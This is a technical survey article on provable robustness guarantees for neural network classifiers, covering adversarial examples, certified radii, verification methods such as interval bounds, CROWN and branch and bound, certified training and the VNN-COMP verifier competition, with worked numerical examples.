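# Provable robustness guarantees for neural networks: assumptions and limits

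## What a robustness guarantee states

A robustness guarantee for a neural network is a proved statement that no change to an input within a stated set can alter the network's answer. The subject draws on machine learning and formal verification, which proves properties of programs. It grew out of the discovery that someone with knowledge of an image classifier can alter a photograph imperceptibly and make the network assign it to another class, often with high confidence. A proof can rule out such alterations for a given input, under assumptions that differ from method to method, whereas testing on more photographs cannot.

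### Classifiers, margins and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes to fit labelled examples. A classifier takes an input x, such as an image's pixel brightnesses listed as n numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score Fᵢ(x) for each class i. Its answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If the input changes, the answer stays the same as long as the original class still scores higher than every other class.

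Security researchers first encountered the problem as evasion. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files that compare a single score g(x) with a threshold. Their attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the file with the lowest score within a maximum distance of x⁰. The search uses gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest and pulling the point back whenever it exceeds the maximum distance. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck before it evades the detector, even where a successful evasion exists.

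Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded on every sample and every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Tailored changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with ordinary noise and still have an adversarial example close to every test image.

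### Robustness at a point

Defining robustness requires specifying what "slightly" means, usually with a norm, which measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every pixel to shift at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes across the whole image.

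Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, give the standard definition. A classifier f is ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

The inputs x′ make up the perturbation set. The guarantee is difficult to prove because it must hold for every one of them. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and if each could take only three values (down, unchanged, up), there would already be about 10³⁷⁴ images to check. Verification solves a minimisation problem instead of checking each image. In their survey of the field, *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) formulate the problem as finding, for each rival class, the smallest lead that the right class has over that rival anywhere in the perturbation set. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust there. A certificate is a proof that the network's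 answer is the same over the whole perturbation set, and the certified radius is a distance within which the proof holds. The certified radius can never exceed the true distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and it is often much smaller.

### A linear example

For example, consider a linear classifier with two input features and the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) and b = −5. It answers "positive" when g(x) is above zero and "negative" when it is below. At x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Because there are only two classes, this score serves as the margin.

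*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance from a point to a linear boundary in closed form. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is |g(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of w, which here is 20/5 = 4. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the point to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. The shortest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary lowers both coordinates by that amount.

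The same classifier at the same point has a radius of 4 in the ℓ2 norm and 2.86 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a radius is meaningless without its norm. Reading the 4 as an ℓ∞ radius would be wrong, because lowering both coordinates by 3 gives (0, 1), where the score is −1 and the classification changes. An ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, the converted radius is 4/√2, or 2.83, which is close to the true 2.86. But for a digit image with 784 pixels, √n is 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.036.

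The radius depends on the margin relative to how fast the score can fall, so the margin alone does not give the radius either. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score at (3, 4) to 200 but leaves the boundary and both radii unchanged.

The sum of absolute weights also explains why images are so vulnerable. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that changing every coordinate by ε can move a linear score by ε times that sum, which grows with the number of coordinates even when each weight is small. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst ℓ∞ change of 0.25.

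### What a certificate leaves undecided

Suppose the true classes divide along the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 30. The point (3, 4), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 25, then belongs to the negative class, and the classifier's answer there is wrong. Its ℓ2 radius is still 4, because the calculation doesn't use the true label. Brau and colleagues distinguish a stable prediction from a correct one. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present these methods, describes a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest class-changing input, which is an adversarial example only if the original answer was right. A classifier that returns the same class for every input can be certified at every point. For this reason the usual measure, certified accuracy, counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate holds at the stated radius. This measure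 requires known labels, which a deployed system doesn't have, so the system can certify a wrong answer.

Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. A network may resist every possible small change even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. The linear classifier is easy to certify, since a one-line formula gives a radius at any point off the boundary, but that radius is tiny where the score is small. At (0, 2), for instance, the score is 3 and the ℓ2 radius is 0.6.

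The drop from 4 to 0.6 illustrates that ε-robustness is local, meaning that it describes a single input. It cannot hold at every input, because any classifier that returns more than one class has a decision boundary, and points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Cullen and colleagues describe a global version that some researchers use instead, in which the classifier may abstain (return no class). Any two inputs within ε of each other must then receive the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. In the linear example, the classifier could abstain whenever the score lies between −2.5 and 2.5. Two points with opposite answers would then differ in score by more than 5, so they would be more than 1 apart in the ℓ2 norm. This makes the classifier globally robust at ε = 1, but it gives no answer for inputs with scores in that range.

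The remaining pair of terms describes the program that looks for the proof. A verifier takes a network, an input and an ε, and returns either "robust" or a failure to prove it. It is sound if it never returns "robust" for an input that is not, and complete if, given enough time, it proves robustness wherever robustness holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the verification side, takes both terms from logic, where a sound method proves only true statements and a complete one proves all of them. Neither is worth much alone. A program that always fails to prove anything is sound, and one that always returns "robust" is complete. (The literature also counts errors in opposite ways: to Li and colleagues a certificate for a non-robust input is a false positive, while the 2022 survey, which treats the verifier as an alarm, files the same mistake under false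 negatives.)

A verifier's result is a guarantee only if the verifier is sound. Completeness concerns how much the verifier can settle. Researchers often give it up because exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the verifier's bounds may be too loose, and the failure alone does not show which.

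### Why adversarial training gives no guarantee

The most common way to make a network harder to fool is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with a single-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss is large when the network gives the right class a low score relative to the others. Adversarial training reduced one digit classifier's error rate on these adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

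Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the true label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes. The attacker chooses a change in S to reach the inner maximum, and the trainer chooses θ to reach the outer minimum. If the inner maximum were known and small enough at some input, it would be a certificate for that input, but it is not known because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks over S. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in S, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, and projects the point back into S after each step.

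Whatever point the search ends on, the loss there cannot exceed the maximum. An attack therefore yields a lower bound on the worst case, and a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the chain:

loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound computed by a verifier.

The usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σ exp(Fᵢ − F_y)), with the sum taken over the wrong classes i. If any wrong class ties with or beats the right one, the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. A proof that the loss stays below 0.69 over the whole set therefore certifies that the network classifies every point in it correctly. If an attack finds no loss above 0.1, the loss could still be 3 at a point the attack didn't test.

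Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues tested one digit classifier at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and found it 95.6% accurate under the single-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. They also found that networks trained only against the single-step attack, at large ε, had no resistance to PGD.

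Mądry and colleagues nonetheless argued for trusting PGD. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, but conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, could check PGD's results because their verifier was complete and some networks were small enough for it to finish. On an adversarially trained digit classifier with 400 hidden units and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03%, while the exact error was 9.74%. PGD had therefore missed existing adversarial examples for 71 of the 10,000 test digits. This is fairly consistent with the conjecture, but PGD missed more at larger limits. For a network trained by another method,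 at a limit of 0.4, PGD found an error of 39.22%, while the exact error was 48.98%.

Adversarially trained networks also tend to be hard to verify. For one such convolutional network with 4,804 units, Tjeng and colleagues could neither certify nor find an adversarial example for 3% of the test digits within 20 minutes each. They settled every digit for a network with the same architecture that had been trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) had proved such a bound for ℓ∞ perturbation sets, and training on bounds of this kind is called certified training. Even with certified training, the guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the finished network, one input at a time. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial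 Distillation* that the best recent methods mix attacks with loose upper bounds, so the quantity they minimise is no longer a sound bound.

### The four parts of a guarantee

The full result for the linear example is that the function 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 gives the answer "positive", with certainty, for all inputs at an ℓ2 distance of less than 4 from (3, 4). This statement specifies an object, a perturbation set, a property and a degree of certainty. If it omitted any of them, readers would tend to assume something stronger than the proof supports.

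**The object** of a guarantee is the model its theorem covers, which may differ from the model in use. Some methods certify a smoothed classifier, which runs a network on noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. These certificates do not apply to the underlying network on its own. Most proofs also treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers round the results of their calculations.

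**The perturbation set** is usually a norm ball around the network's input. An ℓ∞ ball of small radius does not contain the image rotated by a few degrees, and it may be a poor model of what an attacker can do. Biggio and colleagues studied PDF attackers who could add content to a file but could not feasibly remove any. A distance limit alone does not express that restriction.

The guaranteed property is most often that the predicted class stays the same. It can also be that the classifier either keeps the same class or abstains, or that its average loss over some population stays below a given number. A classifier with this last property can still fail completely on particular inputs.

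The **certainty** of a guarantee is either absolute or probabilistic, and a probabilistic guarantee must specify what is random. Li and colleagues call a verification method probabilistic if, given a non-robust input, it withholds the certificate with at least a set probability, such as 99.9%, where the randomness is independent of the input. The randomness comes from the method's own random draws. At 99.9%, 10,000 separate runs, each on a non-robust input, should produce at most ten false certificates on average. The figure does not mean that 99.9% of inputs are safe, or that 99.9% of the changes in the perturbation set are harmless, which would offer little protection because an attacker would choose from the rest.

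## Bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs

Bounding methods calculate how low and how high a network's outputs can go while the input ranges over the perturbation set. One formula is enough to certify a linear classifier, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. A neural network's outputs can change at different rates for different inputs, because the network alternates linear and nonlinear steps. The linear steps multiply the current numbers by weights and add constants. In the nonlinear steps, each unit (or neuron) transforms its own number, most commonly with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

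A very small network is enough to compare the methods. Let x range over [−1, 1], let two neurons a and b both compute ReLU(x), and let y = a − b. The two neurons cancel, so y is 0 for every x. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the only other class's score by 0.7 + y. The true margin is then 0.7 everywhere, and a method certifies the network if it can prove that y stays above −0.7.

### Exact verification

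A ReLU neuron is either active, passing on a positive input unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0 for a negative input. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is linear, and linear programming (the standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the exact minimum of the lead. The example has four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If both neurons are active, y = x − x = 0, and if both are inactive, y = 0 − 0 = 0. If only one is active, x must be both at least 0 and at most 0, so x = 0 and again y = 0.

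With k ReLU neurons, each either active or inactive, there are 2ᵏ combinations of modes, and exact verifiers are designed to avoid checking most of them. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints but may break some of the ReLU relations, then repairs those relations one at a time. It considers a neuron's two modes separately only when repeated repairs fail.

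Tjeng and colleagues leave the search to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·d and z ≤ x − l·(1 − d), where d is 0 or 1.

Setting d = 1 forces z = x, and d = 0 forces z = 0. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the perturbation set needs no d. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, those whose input can take either sign. This number usually grows with ε.

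Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. They did so by encoding logical formulas as networks, an idea that the field's annual competition also uses to test verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each a list of clauses of the form "p or q or r". A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − p − q − r) can encode such a clause. It outputs 0 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 1 if all are 0, so the sum of these neurons' outputs is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Further neurons rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that settled all such networks in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists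 believe is impossible.

This result concerns the worst case over all networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Reluplex's main test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Hard cases remain even among networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues report results for a leading verifier on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each. The verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the problems overall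 and on 14% for the worst network.

NP-completeness also means that the answer "not robust" is generally easier to check than the answer "robust". An input that violates the property is a short proof of non-robustness, which anyone can check by running the network. No comparably short proof of robustness is known in general, so someone who receives the answer "robust" usually has to trust the verifier's code.

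### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounding method that requires the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases c lie in a box with centre μ and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wμ + c and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it directly to the lower and upper limits. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. The bounds are sound because each box contains every value that the neurons can reach.

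In the example, IBP finds that a and b each lie in [0, 1], and concludes that y lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The lower bound on the lead is therefore 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so IBP fails to certify the network even though it is robust. The value y = −1 requires a = 0 and b = 1, which no single x can produce, but IBP ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. These overestimates build up from layer to layer, so for deep networks trained in the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually too wide to prove robustness.

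### Linear bounds and their slopes

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps some of the dependence on the input by bounding each neuron between two lines instead of two constants. For an unstable neuron whose input x lies between l and u, the upper line, u(x − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over that interval. The lower line is αx, where the slope α is any number from 0 to 1. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a norm ball has a closed-form formula, as for a linear classifier.

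In the example the upper line is (x + 1)/2, which gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

The maximum of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is 1/2 + |1/2 − α|, and the lower bound on y is its negative. Slopes 0 and 1 therefore both give [−1, 1], which is no better than intervals. With slope 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes [−0.5, 0.5]. The lead is then at least 0.2, which certifies the network.

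CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if it is smaller, to minimise the area between the two lines. In the example, the areas are equal, and either choice gives [−1, 1]. α-CROWN instead optimises the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. α-CROWN can also tune the bounds on hidden layers together with those on the output. This matters in deep networks because loose limits l and u in an early layer loosen the bounds in every later layer. But no choice of slope brings the bound in the example below 0.5.

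### Branch and bound

Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes the remaining error. On [0, 1] both neurons are active, so y = x − x = 0, and on [−1, 0] both output 0, so y is also 0. The worst case over the two halves is therefore 0, and the verifier recovers the true lead of 0.7.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It computes a bound for a problem, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem in two and repeats on each half. Verifiers usually also run an attack, since a single violating input ends the search. Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs, such as ACAS Xu's five. For images, verifiers usually split an unstable neuron into its active and inactive modes. Because a network has finitely many neurons, this search is complete if the verifier uses exact arithmetic and solves each final linear problem exactly, but the number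 of subproblems can double with every split.

Splitting a neuron adds a constraint such as x ≥ 0, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use because it takes the minimum over the whole input box. β-CROWN includes the constraint by multiplying it by a number β ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier has split only neuron a and is working on the branch where a is active, so that a = x. The upper line for b gives

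y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2,

and the minimum over [−1, 1] is −1, at x = −1. That point isn't in the branch. Since x ≥ 0 everywhere in the branch, subtracting βx from the right-hand side keeps the inequality true there. With β = 1/2 the terms in x cancel and the bound improves from −1 to −1/2. β-CROWN tunes β by gradient ascent together with the slopes, and it can do this for thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Splitting b as well closes the rest of the gap.

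Results from the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how much branching adds. Ladner and colleagues included a baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. Of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, SuperSimple proved 54, while the leading branch-and-bound verifiers proved all 139.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Interval and linear bounds are both convex relaxations. They replace the set of values the network can reach with a larger convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, because minimising over it is much easier. For one unstable ReLU neuron, the smallest possible convex set is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and x and above by CROWN's upper line. In the example, the triangles at x = 0 allow a to be 1/2 while b is 0. Any method that relaxes the two neurons separately must therefore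 allow y = 1/2, however long it runs. α-CROWN already gives the best bound of this kind.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, extended this observation to a family of verifiers. They proved that many existing methods, including CROWN, are restricted versions of a single linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron, so none of them can produce tighter bounds than its optimum. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that program for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The optimal bounds did little to narrow the gap between the robustness that faster relaxations could certify and the upper limit on robustness found by attacks. They proved that the barrier exists, but measured its size only on particular networks. The theorem also assumes that the verifier relaxes each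 neuron separately and doesn't split the problem, so branch and bound can produce tighter bounds.

Interval analysis has stricter limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some true robustness statement about those points. They also proved that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with interval certificates at that radius, even though the balls of that radius around the points don't touch.

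The negative theorem is compatible with an earlier positive one, though the two seem to conflict. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that its interval bounds on every box match the function's true range to within the tolerance. The results are compatible because this theorem constructs a network for a given function and tolerance, whereas the negative theorem starts with a given network and finds a true statement about it that interval bounds cannot prove. The constructed network may be enormous, and training may never find it.

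Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that some simple functions of several variables, such as max(x₁, x₂), have no ReLU network for which single-neuron relaxations, even the triangle, give the exact range on every box. The obvious network for max(x₁, x₂) computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the unit square, the triangle's upper line gives this network an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

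### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation puts a convex set around the joint values of several neurons. In the example, the points (x, a, b) that occur all satisfy a = b. The smallest convex set around them satisfies it too, so y = 0 follows without splitting. The number of linear constraints needed to describe a joint set can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in it, so verifiers use small groups of neurons or add a few joint constraints, known as cutting planes, where they help most. The competition's regular winner, α,β-CROWN, combines these cutting planes with the bounds and splits described above.

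Semidefinite relaxations relate all the neurons at once through the products of their values. They start from the fact that z = ReLU(x) exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0 (*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, 2025). They then treat every product of two variables as a separate unknown, which makes the constraints linear. The relaxation doesn't require these unknowns to equal the true products, only that the matrix of unknowns be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from the unknowns, is at least zero.

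In the example, the standard semidefinite relaxation gives a bound no tighter than the triangle relaxation does. It still allows a solution with x = 0, a = 1/2 and b = 0, in which the variable representing the product a(b − x) equals −1/2. In the real network, a and b − x are both non-negative, so their product can't be negative.

The doubly non-negative relaxation excludes this solution by requiring such products to be non-negative too. Write a⁻ = a − x and b⁻ = b − x, both of which are at least 0. Because a − b = a⁻ − b⁻,

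(a − b)² = (a − b)(a⁻ − b⁻) = a·a⁻ + b·b⁻ − a·b⁻ − b·a⁻.

The ReLU constraints make the first two products zero, and the other two are non-negative, so (a − b)² is at most 0. The semidefinite condition makes it at least 0. Therefore a = b, and the relaxation proves y = 0 without splitting.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights. The relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances, while the standard semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. But the table of products has n² entries, where n is proportional to the number of neurons, and each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to n³. In a test of computing requirements, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

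To reduce the computation, Zhang and colleagues write the table as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. This leaves 2n unknowns instead of n², but the problem is no longer convex, and the search may stop at a local minimum. The value there can lie above the true minimum, so a second calculation must confirm that the search found the global minimum before the value can serve as a valid lower bound. Depending on the network's shape, the search found the global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, and the check never accepted a wrong result. However, the check as implemented is a semidefinite program as large as the original, and the published speed comparison covers only the search. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work a faster check and the question of whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) instead aims to bring the tightness of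 semidefinite relaxation to bound propagation.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Certified training changes the network so that bounds that take little compute are good enough. Its basic tool is the interval loss, the usual cross-entropy loss with the right class's lead over each other class replaced by its IBP lower bound. In the example, the true loss is log(1 + e^(−0.7)), about 0.40, for every x. The interval loss is log(1 + e^(0.3)), about 0.85, which is above the certification threshold of log 2 (0.69).

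Now let the output be y = c·a − c·b for some weight c. The output is 0 whatever c is, so changing c does not affect the ordinary or adversarial training loss. But IBP bounds y by [−c, c], so the interval loss falls as c shrinks, and IBP certifies the network once c is below 0.7. Interval training thus shrinks weights that make the bounds loose. In a useful network, many of those weights also carry information, which helps explain why training on the interval loss alone lowers ordinary accuracy so much.

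Networks trained on linear relaxations have consistently performed worse than networks trained on intervals, as Melis and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, even though tighter relaxations approximate the worst-case loss more closely. One explanation, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN's slope rule can cause such a discontinuity. For a single output ReLU(x) with x in [−1, u], the rule sets the slope to 0 if u is slightly below 1, which gives a lower bound of 0. If u is slightly above 1, it sets the slope to 1, which gives a lower bound of −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore move the bound by 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

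Mao and colleagues also found that interval training brings a network's interval bounds closer to its exact ones, while training on other relaxations doesn't. This may be because, with slope 0.5, the bound on y is [−c/2, c/2], so the network is already certifiable at weight c = 1.3 and training is less likely to simplify it.

The best recent methods for ReLU networks differ in how they mix an attack with intervals:

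- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average, (1 − m) × (loss under attack) + m × (interval loss). In the example with c = 1 and m = 0.01, this gives about 0.41, close to the true 0.40.
- **SABR** computes the interval loss on a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole perturbation set. If the attack ends at x = 0.6 and the box has half-width 0.2, the interval for y shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.4], but it no longer covers most of the inputs.
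- **TAPS** passes intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the second part, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate.
- **CC-DIST** adds a teacher, a network that has already undergone adversarial training, and trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features.

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, also uses a teacher but imitates its predictions instead of its features. Its loss is

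(1 − m) × KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at the attacked x) + m × (interval loss of the student).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, and the attack targets the student. Melis and colleagues argue that this gives the student a gentler target. The usual loss keeps falling however large the right class's lead grows, while the divergence is smallest at a finite lead, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for the two classes. If the teacher gives one class 0.8 and another 0.1, the ideal lead between them is log 8, or about 2.1.

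The experiments support mixing the two losses more clearly than they support this particular way of mixing them. The verifier certified a large share of the images for the students, but for each teacher it certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering m on one dataset first raised certified accuracy and then made it collapse, so some interval loss is essential. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves, with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images. The advantage over CC-DIST's published result on the same task was only about half a point, so the choice of teacher and tuning may account for much of the larger difference.

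### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition, in which seven verifiers completed the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and an extended track had nine. The teams fixed their settings before the organisers published the final test problems. The verifiers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with up to six hours for each benchmark.

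A verifier earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, nothing if it doesn't settle the problem, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, then add up the scaled scores.

| Verifier | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
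| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

The table gives scores for the regular track, with the 2025 column taken from the stricter of that year's two scorings. Each score rates a verifier against its rivals on that year's benchmarks, so the two columns do not measure progress over time. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN's team had won four times in a row by 2024. The team has now won six times, and in 2026 its verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new entrant that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Five other newcomers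 entered in 2026 and finished between seventh and last.

The scoring only partly tests soundness, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A false "robust" is therefore penalised only if another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox, whose developer describes its "robust" answers as high-confidence but unsound, searches samples of inputs and reports "robust" if the output range it finds contains no violation. In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, once requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors. SobolBox had 55 wrong answers under the first rule and 437 under the second. One benchmark tests for such errors directly, using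 hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "robust" answer.

The largest network in either year was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Some of its problems are easier than its size suggests because they allow changes to only a single pixel. The number of inputs that can vary often affects difficulty more than the number of parameters does. In 2026, the two leading verifiers settled 20 of 21 problems on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems. The benchmark's designers had already removed the problems that CROWN could prove by itself.

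Memory is another obstacle. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes to reduce memory use by dividing the verification of one large network into a sequence of smaller problems. Architecture is also an obstacle. The competition's vision transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models, but the benchmark's designers shrank them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters so that the verifiers could handle them.

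## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. When a network's constant is known, the scores it already computes are enough to give a certificate, whereas a verifier has to compute new bounds for every input. The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has a constant of 5, so a score of 20 gave an ℓ2 radius of 20/5 = 4. In a deep network, it is difficult to keep the constant small without losing the ability to classify.

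### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and suppose that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ, with ℓ2 norms on both sides. Let y be the winning class at x, i any other class, and u the change in the scores when x moves by δ. The lead of y over i then changes by u_y − u_i, which is the dot product of u with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2·‖u‖, and therefore by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The smallest lead is the margin, and the answer cannot change while √2·L‖δ‖ stays below it. This gives

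radius = margin / (√2·L).

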